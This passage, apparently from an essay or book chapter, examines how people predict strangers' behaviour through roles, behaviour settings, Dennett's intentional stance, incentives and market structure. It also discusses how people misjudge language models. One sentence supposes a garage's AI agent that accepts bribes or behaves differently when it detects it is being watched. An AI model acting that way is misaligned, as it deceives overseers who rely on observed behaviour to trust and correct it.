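| The same customer hears the complaint | 1,328 |
| A different postal worker hears the complaint | 1,352 |
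| A different customer hears the complaint | 1,566 |

Replacing one postal worker with another hardly slowed readers down, while replacing one customer with another slowed them by more than 200 milliseconds. This comes close to measuring Schutz's point that the letter writer knows postal workers only as a type. But the paper has no statistical test of the small difference between a new postal worker and an unchanged customer, so "hardly" rests on the averages alone.

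The evidence is stronger for actions than for knowledge. Before collecting data, Baker and colleagues had planned to discard any reading time far from that reader's average. They later decided this was a mistake because the rule removes the slow responses they were predicting, and the journal paper drops only pauses of more than ten seconds. Their reasoning is sound, but they changed the rule after seeing the data. Under the original rule, the main result on actions holds, but the difference between the doctor and the other patient disappears. The readers' surprise ratings, which don't depend on this rule, still show the same pattern. Baker and colleagues also concede that readers may not have thought about what the doctor knows and may simply have expected a doctor to say what doctors usually say.

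All the participants in the 2026 studies lived in the United States, and the stories named every role in words. The results may not apply to other cultures or to settings where people can identify roles only by uniforms. The paper also doesn't claim that people reason faster from roles than from beliefs and desires.

None of these experiments tests whether the expectations are accurate. The researchers invented the stories, so the readers' expectations could not be checked against a real mechanic. A community can share an expectation about a role that nobody performs. The philosopher Megan Henricks Stotts gives an example in *A Behavioral Theory of Social Institutions* (2026). A sports league announces that a doctor will attend every game and stop play when serious injury is likely, but it never assigns doctors. The spectators and the league's leaders assume that doctors are watching. If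 they read a story in which play continued through obvious danger, they would presumably be as surprised as Baker's readers were by the mechanic, but their expectation would not help them predict what happens in a real game.

Stotts concludes that an institution consists of what people actually do, in roles whose holders copy at least some of what earlier holders did. If so, copying also makes a role a good guide to how a stranger will behave. The customer at the garage has never seen this mechanic work, but the mechanic learned the job from people who worked much like the mechanics the customer has seen.

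### Children in a Kansas town

The classic evidence on accuracy comes from Oskaloosa, a small town in Kansas. The psychologist Roger Barker went there in the late 1940s because he had studied children in laboratories for more than a decade and realised that he knew little about what they did all day. Barker and his colleague Herbert Wright, who called the town "Midwest" in their publications, worked with their team to follow children through ordinary days and record what the children did and what happened around them. According to *People, places, things and communities* (McGann, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), the theory that came out of this work began with observations of 16 children.

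Barker expected to explain each action by what had just happened to the child, such as an instruction from a parent or a question from a friend. But as Heft and colleagues recount, children typically responded in kind to fewer than half of the things that people said or did to them. Their behaviour was still orderly. They acted like pupils in the classroom and like customers in the shops, mostly without anyone telling them to. Barker noticed that one child's behaviour varied more between places than different children's behaviour varied within the same place. Knowing that a child was at a music lesson or playing dodgeball was more useful for predicting what she was doing than knowing which child she was.

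Barker called these places "behaviour settings". A setting, such as a church service, includes the usual pattern of activity as well as the location and the objects in it, so an empty church isn't one. *Through the Magical Pink Walkway* quotes Barker as writing that settings "coerce behavior in accordance with their own dynamic patterning". The coercion comes largely from the participants, who have to limit what they do to take part and, in doing so, keep the setting going for everyone else.

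Predicting behaviour from settings is partly circular. If a setting is partly a pattern of behaviour, it is unsurprising that people at a church service behave as people usually do at church services. The finding is still informative, because an observer can learn that a child is at church before seeing what the child does there, and because children might have turned out to behave much the same everywhere. But it doesn't show that places cause all the differences. Adults choose many of their settings, and someone who spends every evening at parties probably differs from most people to begin with. Children in the 1950s had less choice, so their behaviour is a better test of the effect of place, though it is a less reliable guide to how adults behave.

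The claim also depends on how exact the prediction has to be. McGann and colleagues call the setting the single best predictor of what a person is doing "at a coarse grain of analysis". An observer who knows that a girl is in an arithmetic lesson can tell that she is probably sitting at a desk and isn't singing, but not whether she'll put her hand up. The same limit applies in Andrews's grocery store. McGann and colleagues add that Barker's team did most of its work in small, traditional communities, and that people today may be in two settings at once, such as a lecture and a conversation on their phones. They also find that the theory treats people as a passive medium for the setting's routines and has no clear account of the individual.

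### Where personality shows

In 1968 the personality psychologist Walter Mischel argued that scores on personality tests seldom correlate above about 0.3 with what people do in a particular situation. He later proposed that how well personality predicts behavior depends on the strength of the situation. A strong situation, such as a red traffic light, makes it clear to everyone what to do. Nearly everyone stops, so seeing someone stop reveals almost nothing about them. In a weak situation, such as a free afternoon, people have to decide for themselves, so their personalities have more effect.

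If this is right, a worker's personality should matter less in jobs that leave little room for choice. Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio (2009), in *A meta‐analytic investigation into the moderating effects of situational strength*, tested the idea by combining earlier studies of how well conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful, organised and dependable, predicts job performance. They used a database of American occupations to estimate how far each job limits people's freedom to decide and how serious the consequences of their decisions are. Conscientiousness predicted performance better in occupations with looser limits and less serious consequences. The same team published an erratum in 2012.

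The result is about how well people do their jobs, not what they do next. It also compares occupations, though two people with the same job title can have very different amounts of freedom. Some kinds of strength also matter more than others. Job satisfaction is less closely linked to performance in jobs with tight constraints, but not in jobs with serious consequences. Knowing a job's constraints is probably more useful for predicting a stranger than knowing its consequences, since a surgeon's decisions have grave consequences but still leave plenty of room for judgement.

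Changing the name of a situation can change what people do. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Some players were told it was called the "Community Game" and others the "Wall Street Game". The payoffs were identical, but players cooperated far more often in the Community Game. The researchers had also asked people who knew the players to pick out those likely to cooperate and those likely to betray, but these predictions were of little use.

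The reply from personality psychology is that a single act is a poor measure of anyone. In 1979 Seymour Epstein showed that people's behaviour looks much more consistent when researchers average it over many days, for the same reason that an exam with fifty questions is more reliable than one with a single question. If a person's behaviour on one occasion correlates with their behaviour on another at r, then their average over n occasions correlates with their average over another n occasions at

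nr / (1 + (n − 1)r),

assuming that all the occasions are equally informative. Suppose that how talkative people are at one moment correlates at only 0.2 with how talkative they are at another. Averages over 10 occasions would then correlate at 0.71, and averages over 30 at 0.88. William Fleeson (2001) found a pattern of this kind by asking people several times a day how they were behaving. Each person varied a great deal from hour to hour, but their averages were very stable from one week to the next.

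Barker and Epstein can both be right, because they were answering different questions. The customer at the garage can predict from the role what the mechanic will do in the next ten seconds. The garage owner choosing between two mechanics wants to know how each will work over the coming year, and averages over many occasions are a better guide to that. Some of the stability in those averages may come from roles, however. A salesperson who talks to customers all day will have a high and steady average for talkativeness, partly because of the job.

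### Strangers who can start work at once

Roles are most useful when people have to cooperate before they have had time to learn about one another. A surgical team or a film crew may assemble in the morning, depend on each other all day and never meet again. Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer (1996) called the trust in such groups "swift trust". Trust usually grows from experience with particular people, but members of a temporary group have no time for that. They begin by acting as if they trusted one another and rely on what they know about each other's professions. This is safer when everyone has a clear role and a reputation to protect. Meyerson and colleagues proposed this as a theory, and it leaves open how much the trust depends on roles and how much on the fear of losing the next job.

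Beth Bechky (2006) studied film crews by working on sets. A crew member who arrives on the first day already knows roughly what a gaffer (the head of lighting) and a grip (who rigs the equipment) do, and so does everyone else, so filming can start almost immediately and the production can replace someone who leaves. Crews also kept teaching and adjusting these roles as they worked, by thanking each other lavishly for doing a job properly, correcting mistakes politely, and joking about people who forgot their place. This is mindshaping, as with the newcomers who learned Oberlin's telephone rule, and it means that the crew's predictability took continual effort. Bechky didn't measure how much time the roles saved or how much they improved the films.

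Melissa Valentine and Amy Edmondson (2015) did measure an effect, in a hospital emergency department that changed how it organised its staff. Under the old system, any nurse might work with any doctor. Everyone had a well-defined role, but a nurse with a question might have to find out which doctor was treating the patient and then interrupt someone they barely knew. Nobody in particular was responsible for moving the patient along. The hospital then divided the department into "pods", each with places for a few doctors and nurses who shared responsibility for a group of patients. Staff took an assigned place at the start of each shift, so the people in a pod changed constantly while its roles stayed the same.

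After the change, patients spent about 40% less time in the department. Staff in a pod told each other what was happening, agreed on which patients to see first and helped one another, much as a permanent team would, even though they often hadn't chosen their colleagues or met them before.

The study compared one hospital with itself before and after a redesign that changed several things at once. Nurses and doctors in a pod worked close to each other and had fewer people to keep track of, which might have saved time whatever their roles. The staff were also doctors and nurses throughout, so the study doesn't compare having roles with having none. Under the old system, a nurse could predict what a doctor would do with a patient, but had trouble finding out which doctor would treat the patient and whether that doctor would feel responsible for answering. The pods made both clear, even to people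 who didn't know the doctor personally.

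## The intentional stance

Roles and norms often leave people with a choice, and so do the rules of a game. The rules of chess determine which moves an opponent may make, but not which one the opponent will choose. To predict the choice, a player can ask what move would make sense for someone trying to win. This works on people and also on chess computers, which hold no place in society and may have no thoughts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the method the intentional stance. It means predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with the beliefs and desires it ought to have. ("Intentional" is a philosophers' term for states that are about something, as a belief can be about the milk in the fridge.)

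### One chess move, three predictions

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) compared three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. Suppose you leave a knight where the computer can take it, but taking it would let you win a rook, which is worth more.

From the physical stance, you would predict the computer's move using the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but nobody could do the calculation.

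From the design stance, you ignore the physics and assume that the program will run as written. Suppose it counts three points for a knight and five for a rook, and looks far enough ahead to include your reply. If taking a knight would lose it a rook, it will score the capture at 3 − 5 = −2 and choose a better move. To predict this you need to know the program, and Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

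From the intentional stance, you assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and can see the trap. Taking the knight would be foolish, so you predict that the computer won't take it.

The three predictions can differ. A program that looks only at its own next move will score the capture at +3 and take the knight. The design stance predicts this, but the intentional stance doesn't. If someone has poured coffee into the machine, it may not move at all, which only the physical stance can predict. The design stance saves work by assuming that nothing is broken, and the intentional stance saves more by also assuming that the design is good.

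Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the general procedure:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

In the second step, the predictor assumes that the agent believes every truth that matters to it and that it has had a chance to learn. A person who watched someone load a gun can't easily claim to have thought it was empty, but nobody expects that person to know how many people in the room wore glasses. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie from someone the agent had reason to trust. The predictor also assumes that the agent wants survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, along with whatever it thinks will help it get them.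 The predictor starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate when the agent falls short.

The intentional stance often narrows an agent's likely actions to a shortlist. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit. But the predictions can be specific when the agent's situation is clear. In one of Dennett's examples, Mrs Gardner answers the phone and says, "You're coming home early?" She learns that the caller is bringing the boss to dinner and asks for a bottle of wine. Anyone listening can predict that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian physicist who predicted the same event from the movements of particles would have to calculate every turn and near miss of the drive.

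### Mental words without a look inside

On the standard view of folk psychology, people predict an action by working out which beliefs and desires inside a person will cause it. Dennett also talks about beliefs and desires, but he attributes them based on the agent's situation. The prediction is the same whether you say that a chess computer "believes" your rook is safe or that it has stored this information.

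Dennett goes further and holds that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. This definition seems to count too many things as having beliefs. One could say that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett answers that we already knew what the lectern would do, so attributing beliefs and desires to it doesn't help us predict anything new.

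When ordinary people explain an action by a belief, they may not be referring to an inner cause. *Beliefs as inner causes* (Curry, 2018) gives the example of someone who confesses to her mother because she believes that her mother loves her unconditionally. She wouldn't have confessed without the belief, but this may mean only that she generally confides in her mother, feels safe with her and expects forgiveness, whatever the mechanism in her head. Curry argues that psychologists have assumed, without producing evidence, that people think of beliefs as parts of an inner mechanism.

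If Curry is right, the intentional stance is closer to everyday mindreading than the standard view suggests. The two still differ in how much the predictor must know about the individual. The customer at the garage can assign the mechanic the beliefs that anyone in the mechanic's position ought to have. But to realise that this mechanic has confused two customers' cars, the customer has to pay attention to the mechanic as an individual.

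Some uses of the stance may not require the concept of belief. According to a review of *Mindshaping* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that young infants treat boxes, hands and teddy bears alike as agents that take the most efficient route to a goal. That would fit the multi-laboratory study in which toddlers anticipated an agent's actions from its goals but not from what it knew.

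Someone using the intentional stance works out what a person will do from that person's goal and circumstances, rather than taking the expected action directly from a role or script. This makes it possible to predict behaviour in situations that no script covers. If petrol catches fire in the garage, the customer expects the mechanic to run or reach for an extinguisher, without knowing any rule about it.

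In practice people combine the intentional stance with knowledge of roles. Dennett imagines a US secretary of state announcing that he is a paid Soviet agent. Nothing like it has ever happened, yet anyone can predict that the president will consult the cabinet and suspend him, and that newspapers will print editorials about it. Dennett credits the intentional stance with these predictions, but they seem to depend just as much on knowing what presidents and newspapers do. People infer others' goals from their roles, then use the intentional stance to work out how they will pursue those goals in a new situation.

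### Real patterns

The intentional stance succeeds even though the predictor knows very little about what produces the behaviour. Dennett explains this by arguing that behaviour contains a real pattern that evolution or a designer put there.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defines a pattern by how much it shortens a description. Listing the dots in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular bars, a short rule can replace the list. If nine dots are wrong, the description must also identify those nine. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one dot, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the exceptions add only about 90 bits. The description is still shorter than the list, so the pattern is real even though it is imperfect. If every dot is as likely to be wrong as right, the rule saves nothing and there is no pattern left.

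Dennett applies the intentional stance to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and all other cells will be off. Some arrangements of cells can work as a computer, so in principle one could play chess, though it might need around ten trillion cells. An observer could predict its next move with certainty by applying the rule to every cell for hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realised that it was playing chess could just look for a good move, at the risk of an occasional mistake.

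Designers put this kind of pattern into chess computers. Dennett says natural selection put it into people and other animals, because creatures that believed and wanted roughly what they ought to were more likely to survive. They don't need to have the principles of rational choice written inside them, any more than a bird needs to contain the principles of aerodynamics. Dennett concedes that this explains why the pattern exists but not how the brain produces it.

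The philosopher Stephen Stich (2011) disputes the appeal to evolution in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*. He points out that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after eating one food may do best to treat everything similar as poisonous, even if most of it is harmless. This weakens Dennett's claim that evolved creatures mostly believe truths, but it matters less for prediction. An observer who knows that the animal wants to avoid poison will still expect it to be careful. But how careful it will be depends on its history and species, and the observer can't work that out just by asking what a rational animal would believe.

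### People who make themselves predictable

In *Mind-making practices*, Victoria McGeer (2015) offers a different explanation, which applies mainly to people. She compares everyday life to learning chess. Beginners train themselves to think in line with the game's rules and strategies, and other players correct them. This training lets them understand what other trained players are doing. If your opponent moves a rook diagonally, you point out the mistake rather than look for a new theory of how they think.

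McGeer argues that people learn in the same way what they should believe given the evidence, what they should want and what they should do about it. They hold themselves to these standards and challenge others who depart from them. A squirrel that runs up a tree to escape a dog merely complies with a standard, whereas people can state a standard, argue about it and change their behaviour to meet it.

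Andrews describes how a failed prediction can lead to this kind of correction. Suppose a colleague arrives late for a meeting and blames the traffic. The excuse will work once or twice, but everyone now knows that the colleague is aware of the traffic, so they expect the colleague to allow for it.

Zawidzki makes the larger claim that mindshaping makes mindreading possible. Minds in a group could differ in indefinitely many ways, which would make it hopeless to work out what each person thought. According to Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, Zawidzki holds that mindshaping makes these minds similar enough for the task to be manageable. Zawidzki (2026) adds that mindshaping continues throughout life, as people regulate themselves to fit social roles that make them easy to interpret. On this account, the mechanic's role helps the customer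 partly because the mechanic has learned to think like a mechanic.

Supporters of mindshaping disagree about how much it explains. In *Mindshaping and Constructing Kinds*, Westfall describes positions ranging from the uncontroversial one that people influence each other's thinking to the view that mindreading happens only when interactions break down.

McGeer's evidence supports a moderate version better than a strong one. She notes that people find it harder to understand those from unfamiliar cultures, and that non-autistic people have as much trouble understanding autistic people as the other way round. Mindshaping would explain this, because these people have learned to follow different norms or have not learned the same ones. But simulation theory seems able to explain it too, since anyone who predicts others by imagining themselves in their place will do badly with people whose minds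 work differently. Correcting people can also require mindreading, since you have to know that a friend holds a belief before you can tell her that the evidence doesn't support it.

Dennett and McGeer give different but compatible reasons for confidence in our predictions. Dennett's applies to anything that evolution or a competent designer has produced. McGeer's explains why people are especially predictable to those who share their norms, and it depends on people continuing to accept correction.

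### When the stance fails

The most obvious difficulty is that people are often irrational. Dennett says that when a prediction fails, we first suspect that the person lacked some information or had different goals, and only then doubt their rationality. Stich replies with the case of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives two cents too little in change. We naturally assume that he isn't very good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to cheat.

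Dennett can answer that the predictor should lower the estimate of the boy's rationality and keep using the stance. This is reasonable, but the ideal of rationality doesn't reveal which mistakes to expect. People predict mistakes from their experience of others and of themselves. In another of Stich's examples, Otto, a factory worker, has to order an evacuation if a red light flashes, but when it flashes he does nothing. If he says that he saw the light and remembered the plan but it never occurred to him to act on it, nobody will accept the excuse. We look for a hidden motive because we can't imagine making that mistake ourselves.

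Another difficulty is that different beliefs and desires may fit the same behaviour. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, with different accounts of what a woman named Ella believes and wants. Both predict her well over the long run and treat occasional failures as noise. Yet they might disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself. Dennett accepts that there may be no further fact about which account describes her real beliefs. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test: a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can translate its physical states into that pattern. This would count against contrived interpretations, though two simple ones might still compete.

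Two interpretations of Ella can have equally good records and still disagree in the case that matters most. For anyone deciding whether she needs help, choosing between them is a more practical problem than working out which beliefs are real. Dennett allows that sufficiently detailed evidence from the design or physical stance might have settled the prediction in advance, so information about what is happening inside her may be the only way to choose.

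Systems can also behave alike while working differently. Stich recalls Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that imitate a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes are modelled closely on Mary's, while Sally produces the same actions by a different method. From the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs and desires, which Dennett accepts because the predictions are the same.

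Dennett stipulates that Sally would match Mary in every situation, but an observer of a real system sees only some situations. Suppose one chess program calculates its moves and another copies them from a database of old games. The two might play identically for fifteen moves and then diverge when they reach a position that isn't in the database.

Dennett argues that two unrelated interpretations are less likely to both fit a system's behaviour as that behaviour becomes more varied. A thermostat's mechanism could just as easily control the water level in a tank, so little in the mechanism makes it "about" temperature. If the thermostat could also see people shivering, buy fuel and work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, far fewer interpretations would fit. Dennett compares this to breaking a code, where a longer message leaves less chance that two unrelated solutions will both make sense.

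The reply is good, but it depends more on the variety of the evidence than on the amount. A thousand routine orders for brake pads are little evidence of what a garage's AI agent would do if a supplier offered it a bribe. They are even weaker evidence if the agent behaves differently when it detects that someone is watching.

### Companies

People often take the intentional stance towards companies. They expect an airline to raise its fares when fuel prices rise, without asking what any particular manager thinks. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List argues that companies resemble AI systems because both can be non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society.

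List's earlier work with Philip Pettit helps explain why a company's beliefs can differ from those of its directors. Suppose three directors agree that they should build a factory only if demand will grow and the site is suitable.

| | Will demand grow? | Is the site suitable? | Should we build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
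| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but majorities of the board accept each condition and reject what follows from them. The board can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and acting on the answers. The company will then build the factory, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. An observer who had read all three minds but didn't know the voting procedure could easily predict the wrong decision. An observer who treated the company as a rational agent that expects demand to grow and considers the site suitable would predict the decision correctly.

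This works because the board follows a procedure that keeps its decisions consistent. If it voted on all three questions separately, there might be no coherent set of beliefs to attribute to the company. An observer can therefore use the intentional stance without knowing the directors' private thoughts, but its success still depends on how the company is organised internally.

### Language models

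People naturally say that a chatbot thinks Paris is in France or wants to be helpful, and these descriptions often predict its next reply. Whether they are literally true depends partly on what beliefs are. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests the term "quasi-belief" for what a system has when its behaviour can be interpreted as showing a belief. The term lets people use the intentional stance without deciding whether the system has a mind.

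In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein required a system to have both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act before they would credit it with beliefs and desires. They found good evidence that language models have such representations, but thought it unclear whether the models' dispositions were stable enough.

Stability is a problem because one model can present many characters, or personas. It may be a careful assistant in one conversation and, if asked, a lying pirate in the next. The pirate's statements are poor evidence of what the assistant will say, so an observer has to know which persona the model is presenting before assigning it beliefs, much as the garage customer has to know who the mechanic is.

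The explanations for why the intentional stance works apply only partly to chatbots. Developers train the models to behave like helpful assistants, which is a kind of design and somewhat resembles mindshaping. But in McGeer's account, people keep correcting themselves and each other after their education ends. A chatbot that apologises when a user corrects it may repeat the mistake in its next conversation if nothing carries over from the first.

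People who predict what a model can do face the problem of Stich's lemonade stand again, because they have to guess which mistakes to expect. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed people whether a person or a model had answered one question correctly, then asked whether the same person or model would answer another correctly, collecting about 19,000 judgements across 79 tasks. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities often didn't follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people's expectations fitted the stronger models less well.

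Those models are now obsolete, so comparing them is mainly of historical interest, but the way people generalise may have changed less. In *Human Learning about AI*, first circulated later in 2024, Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that people judged AI by what humans find easy or hard. If an AI system failed at something easy for humans, people took this as strong evidence that it was bad at other things too, though it might not be. In a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice, people lost trust after answers that were less like a human's, even when those answers were no more informative about the chatbot's quality.

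People can also be too trusting. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that users overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' standard explanations. Longer explanations made users more confident without making the answers more accurate. A detailed explanation from a human adviser is usually some sign of knowledge, because most people struggle to explain at length something they don't understand. Language models can produce a detailed explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

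## Incentives, markets and sanctions

An airline's decision to raise fares when fuel prices rise is predictable partly because its managers have little choice. If they kept fares below costs for long enough, the airline would run out of money, whatever they believed or wanted. An incentive is a reward or penalty attached to an action that changes which action benefits a person most. Strong incentives can be a better guide to what someone will do than familiarity with that person.

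### When the situation leaves little choice

Rational-choice theory explains behaviour by assuming that people choose whatever best serves their preferences. Most philosophers have read it as a theory of what happens in people's heads, which it describes poorly. People often settle for an option that is good enough, and they sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argue that rational choice theory's best predictions don't rely on this psychology. They think the theory is "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained". In those conditions an observer can work out people's interests from their position and predict that they will act as if pursuing them, without claiming that they calculate how to do so.

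*Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (Protevi, 2016) discusses one of their examples, which comes from James Scott's work on peasants who live close to starvation and therefore avoid risk. Suppose a family needs 80 sacks of grain a year. Its usual crop always yields 100, while a new one yields 160 in a good year and 60 in a bad one, with equal chances. The new crop yields more on average (110 sacks), but it would leave the family hungry about every other year. An observer can predict that almost any such family will plant the usual crop. A rich farmer with a full barn could reasonably plant either, so to predict that choice the observer would need to know how the farmer feels about risk.

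Another example is the firm in a competitive market, which economists expect to maximise its profits whether its owner loves money, copies a successful rival or follows habit. Competition removes firms that stray too far from what is profitable, much as natural selection removes badly adapted animals. Political parties are also easier to predict than individual voters. Satz and Ferejohn attribute this to competition, which seems right, since a party that ignores voters can lose office, while someone who votes on a whim loses almost nothing.

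In each case the pattern would stay the same if different people filled the same positions. Satz and Ferejohn conclude that the structure explains more here than anyone's psychology does. The opposing view, methodological individualism, is that only individuals' actions can explain social events. Satz and Ferejohn accept that a structural explanation must fit at least one plausible account of what individuals think. But several accounts may fit equally well, as with the three owners, and choosing one wouldn't improve the prediction.

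The argument is convincing where the pressure is strong and quick. It is weaker for a company whose investors will tolerate ten years of losses, or for a monopoly that makes money whatever it does. In those cases an observer would want to know what the managers are trying to achieve. An observer also can't infer people's goals from the structure alone. The prediction about the peasants assumes that they want to eat, which is safe because nearly everyone does.

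### Traders who bid at random

If structure explains so much, a market might work well even when its traders don't think. The economist Gary Becker took a step towards this idea in 1962 by showing that people who choose at random within their budgets still buy less of something when its price rises. For example, shoppers who spend a random share of $20 on apples spend $10 on average, which buys ten apples at $1 each but only five at $2.

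In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) tested the idea on a whole market by replacing human traders with programs that bid at random. They used a double auction, in which buyers call out bids while sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. Each market had twelve traders. Every buyer had a private value for each unit, and every seller had a private cost.

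*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the programs, which drew each price at random from 1 to 200 and had no memory or strategy. Some could name any price in that range. Others had what Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint, which stopped buyers from bidding above their value and sellers from asking less than their cost. Gode and Sunder compared both kinds of program with business students, using five patterns of supply and demand.

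They measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved. Suppose two buyers value an item at $100 and $60, and two sellers can supply it for $40 and $80. The best result is a single trade between the $100 buyer and the $40 seller, which creates a gain of $60. If the $100 buyer deals with the $80 seller and the $60 buyer with the $40 seller, each trade creates a gain of $20. The total is $40, so the market is 67% efficient.

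| Traders | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Business students | Close to 99% |
| Random programs that could not make a loss | Close to 99% |
| Random programs with no limit | No more than about 90% |

In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that the programs that could not make a loss used a strategy written in one line of code. He and Gode had written it for a course in which students designed trading programs, and the result surprised them so much that they spent months looking for bugs. They then built a simple mathematical model of a similar auction, in which expected efficiency never fell below about 80%.

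The example with two buyers helps explain why random bidding works. The buyer who values the item at $100 bids above $60 on 40% of turns, while the buyer who values it at $60 can never do so. The auction gives priority to the highest bid, so the buyer who values the item more usually gets it, although neither program is designed to achieve this.

The results for prices are less impressive. Economists expect prices to settle at the equilibrium, where the quantity buyers want equals the quantity sellers offer. Gode and Sunder reported that prices in the constrained programs' markets moved towards it. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) replied that this depended on the markets' supply and demand, and that average prices could be far from equilibrium when the two were asymmetric. According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009), Cliff and Bruten found that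 average prices came close to equilibrium only when the supply and demand curves were about equally steep.

A flat supply curve shows the problem. Suppose every seller has a cost of $50 and together they have more units than buyers want. The equilibrium price is $50, because sellers would undercut each other until they reached it. But the random sellers ask anything from $50 to $200, so every trade happens at $50 or more and the average must be too high. *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) points out that Vernon Smith used flat curves in the 1962 experiments that first showed how well people do in these auctions. Cliff and Bruten got much closer to human results with programs that adjusted their profit margins as they traded, a very simple form of learning.

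Some later work supports Gode and Sunder. *A single-item continuous double auction game* (2012) cites a 2008 paper by Othman that found an error in the mathematics behind Cliff and Bruten's critique. But even if the random programs produce the right average price, their individual prices vary far more than those of human traders. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, found that the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random programs, 1.70 for human traders with some practice, and 1.74 for a model with simple learning. They compare the random market to a grain exchange where one buyer pays $624 for a contract, the next $371 and the next $736, and where the same thing happens every day. Predicting the next price therefore requires knowing that people learn from earlier trades.

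Gjerstad and Shachat also argue that Gode and Sunder's "budget constraint" isn't a rule of the market. A buyer who values an item at $100 may well have $500 to spend, and no organiser could know that a bid of $300 was a mistake. The buyer avoids such a bid because he doesn't want to lose money. They conclude that the high efficiency depends on the traders being minimally rational, as well as on the auction. They seem to be right, and Sunder comes close to agreeing in a later account, where he assumes that traders "have the judgment to avoid losses", though this is still very little to assume about a stranger.

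A market's efficiency also depends on the details of its rules. In Gode and Sunder's auction, each trade cancelled all outstanding bids and asking prices, so everyone had to name a new price. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, ran similar markets with 200 programs that named random prices. Average efficiency was 91.0% when trades cleared the old offers and 49.7% when the offers stayed. When the offers stayed, each program could name only one price, and an unlucky draw could leave it without a trade. People would probably revise a bad offer without being made to, so they need this rule less than the programs do.

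Programs that trade at random can also show when an observer is reading too much into people's behaviour. In experiments with human traders, a price ceiling affects the market even when it is set above the equilibrium price, where in theory it should do nothing. Economists had attributed this to traders changing their strategies in response to the ceiling. Ladley reports that Gode and Sunder later reproduced five of seven such effects with programs that had no strategies.

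### An auction in which nobody has to guess

Human traders in a double auction can still gain by guessing what others will accept. Some auctions have rules that remove this reason to think about other people's minds. The best-known example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

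Suppose a used tow truck is worth $800 to you. The table shows your gain from three possible bids, depending on the highest bid that anyone else makes.

| Highest rival bid | You bid $700 | You bid $800 | You bid $900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| $750 | 0 | $50 | $50 |
| $850 | 0 | 0 | −$50 |
| $950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding $800 is at least as good as the other bids in every row. Your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay, so bidding any less can only lose you a truck you would have been glad to buy, and bidding any more can only win you one for more than it's worth to you. A bid of $800 is therefore at least as good as any other, whether your rivals are experts or fools and whatever they think of you.

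In an ordinary sealed auction, where the winner pays their own bid, you would have to guess what your rivals will bid. If you expected the highest rival bid to be $500, you would bid a little over $500. Your rivals would be guessing about you too, so each bidder's best choice would depend on what they thought the others expected.

Predicting bids under the second-price rule still requires several assumptions about the bidders. They must know what the truck is worth to them, and this value must not depend on what the others know. A low bid from a rival mechanic who has inspected the engine, for example, is a reason to think the truck is worth less than $800. Bidders must also care only about their own gain. A spiteful rival who expected you to bid $800 might bid $799 to make you pay more. A group of bidders could agree to keep their bids low, and a dishonest seller could add a false bid just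 below yours.

Bidders also have to understand that the rule can make other people's thoughts irrelevant, and many don't. In laboratory experiments published in 1987, John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found that people kept bidding more than the item was worth to them in second-price auctions. They did much better when the price rose in public and they only had to decide when to drop out, although the best strategy is essentially the same.

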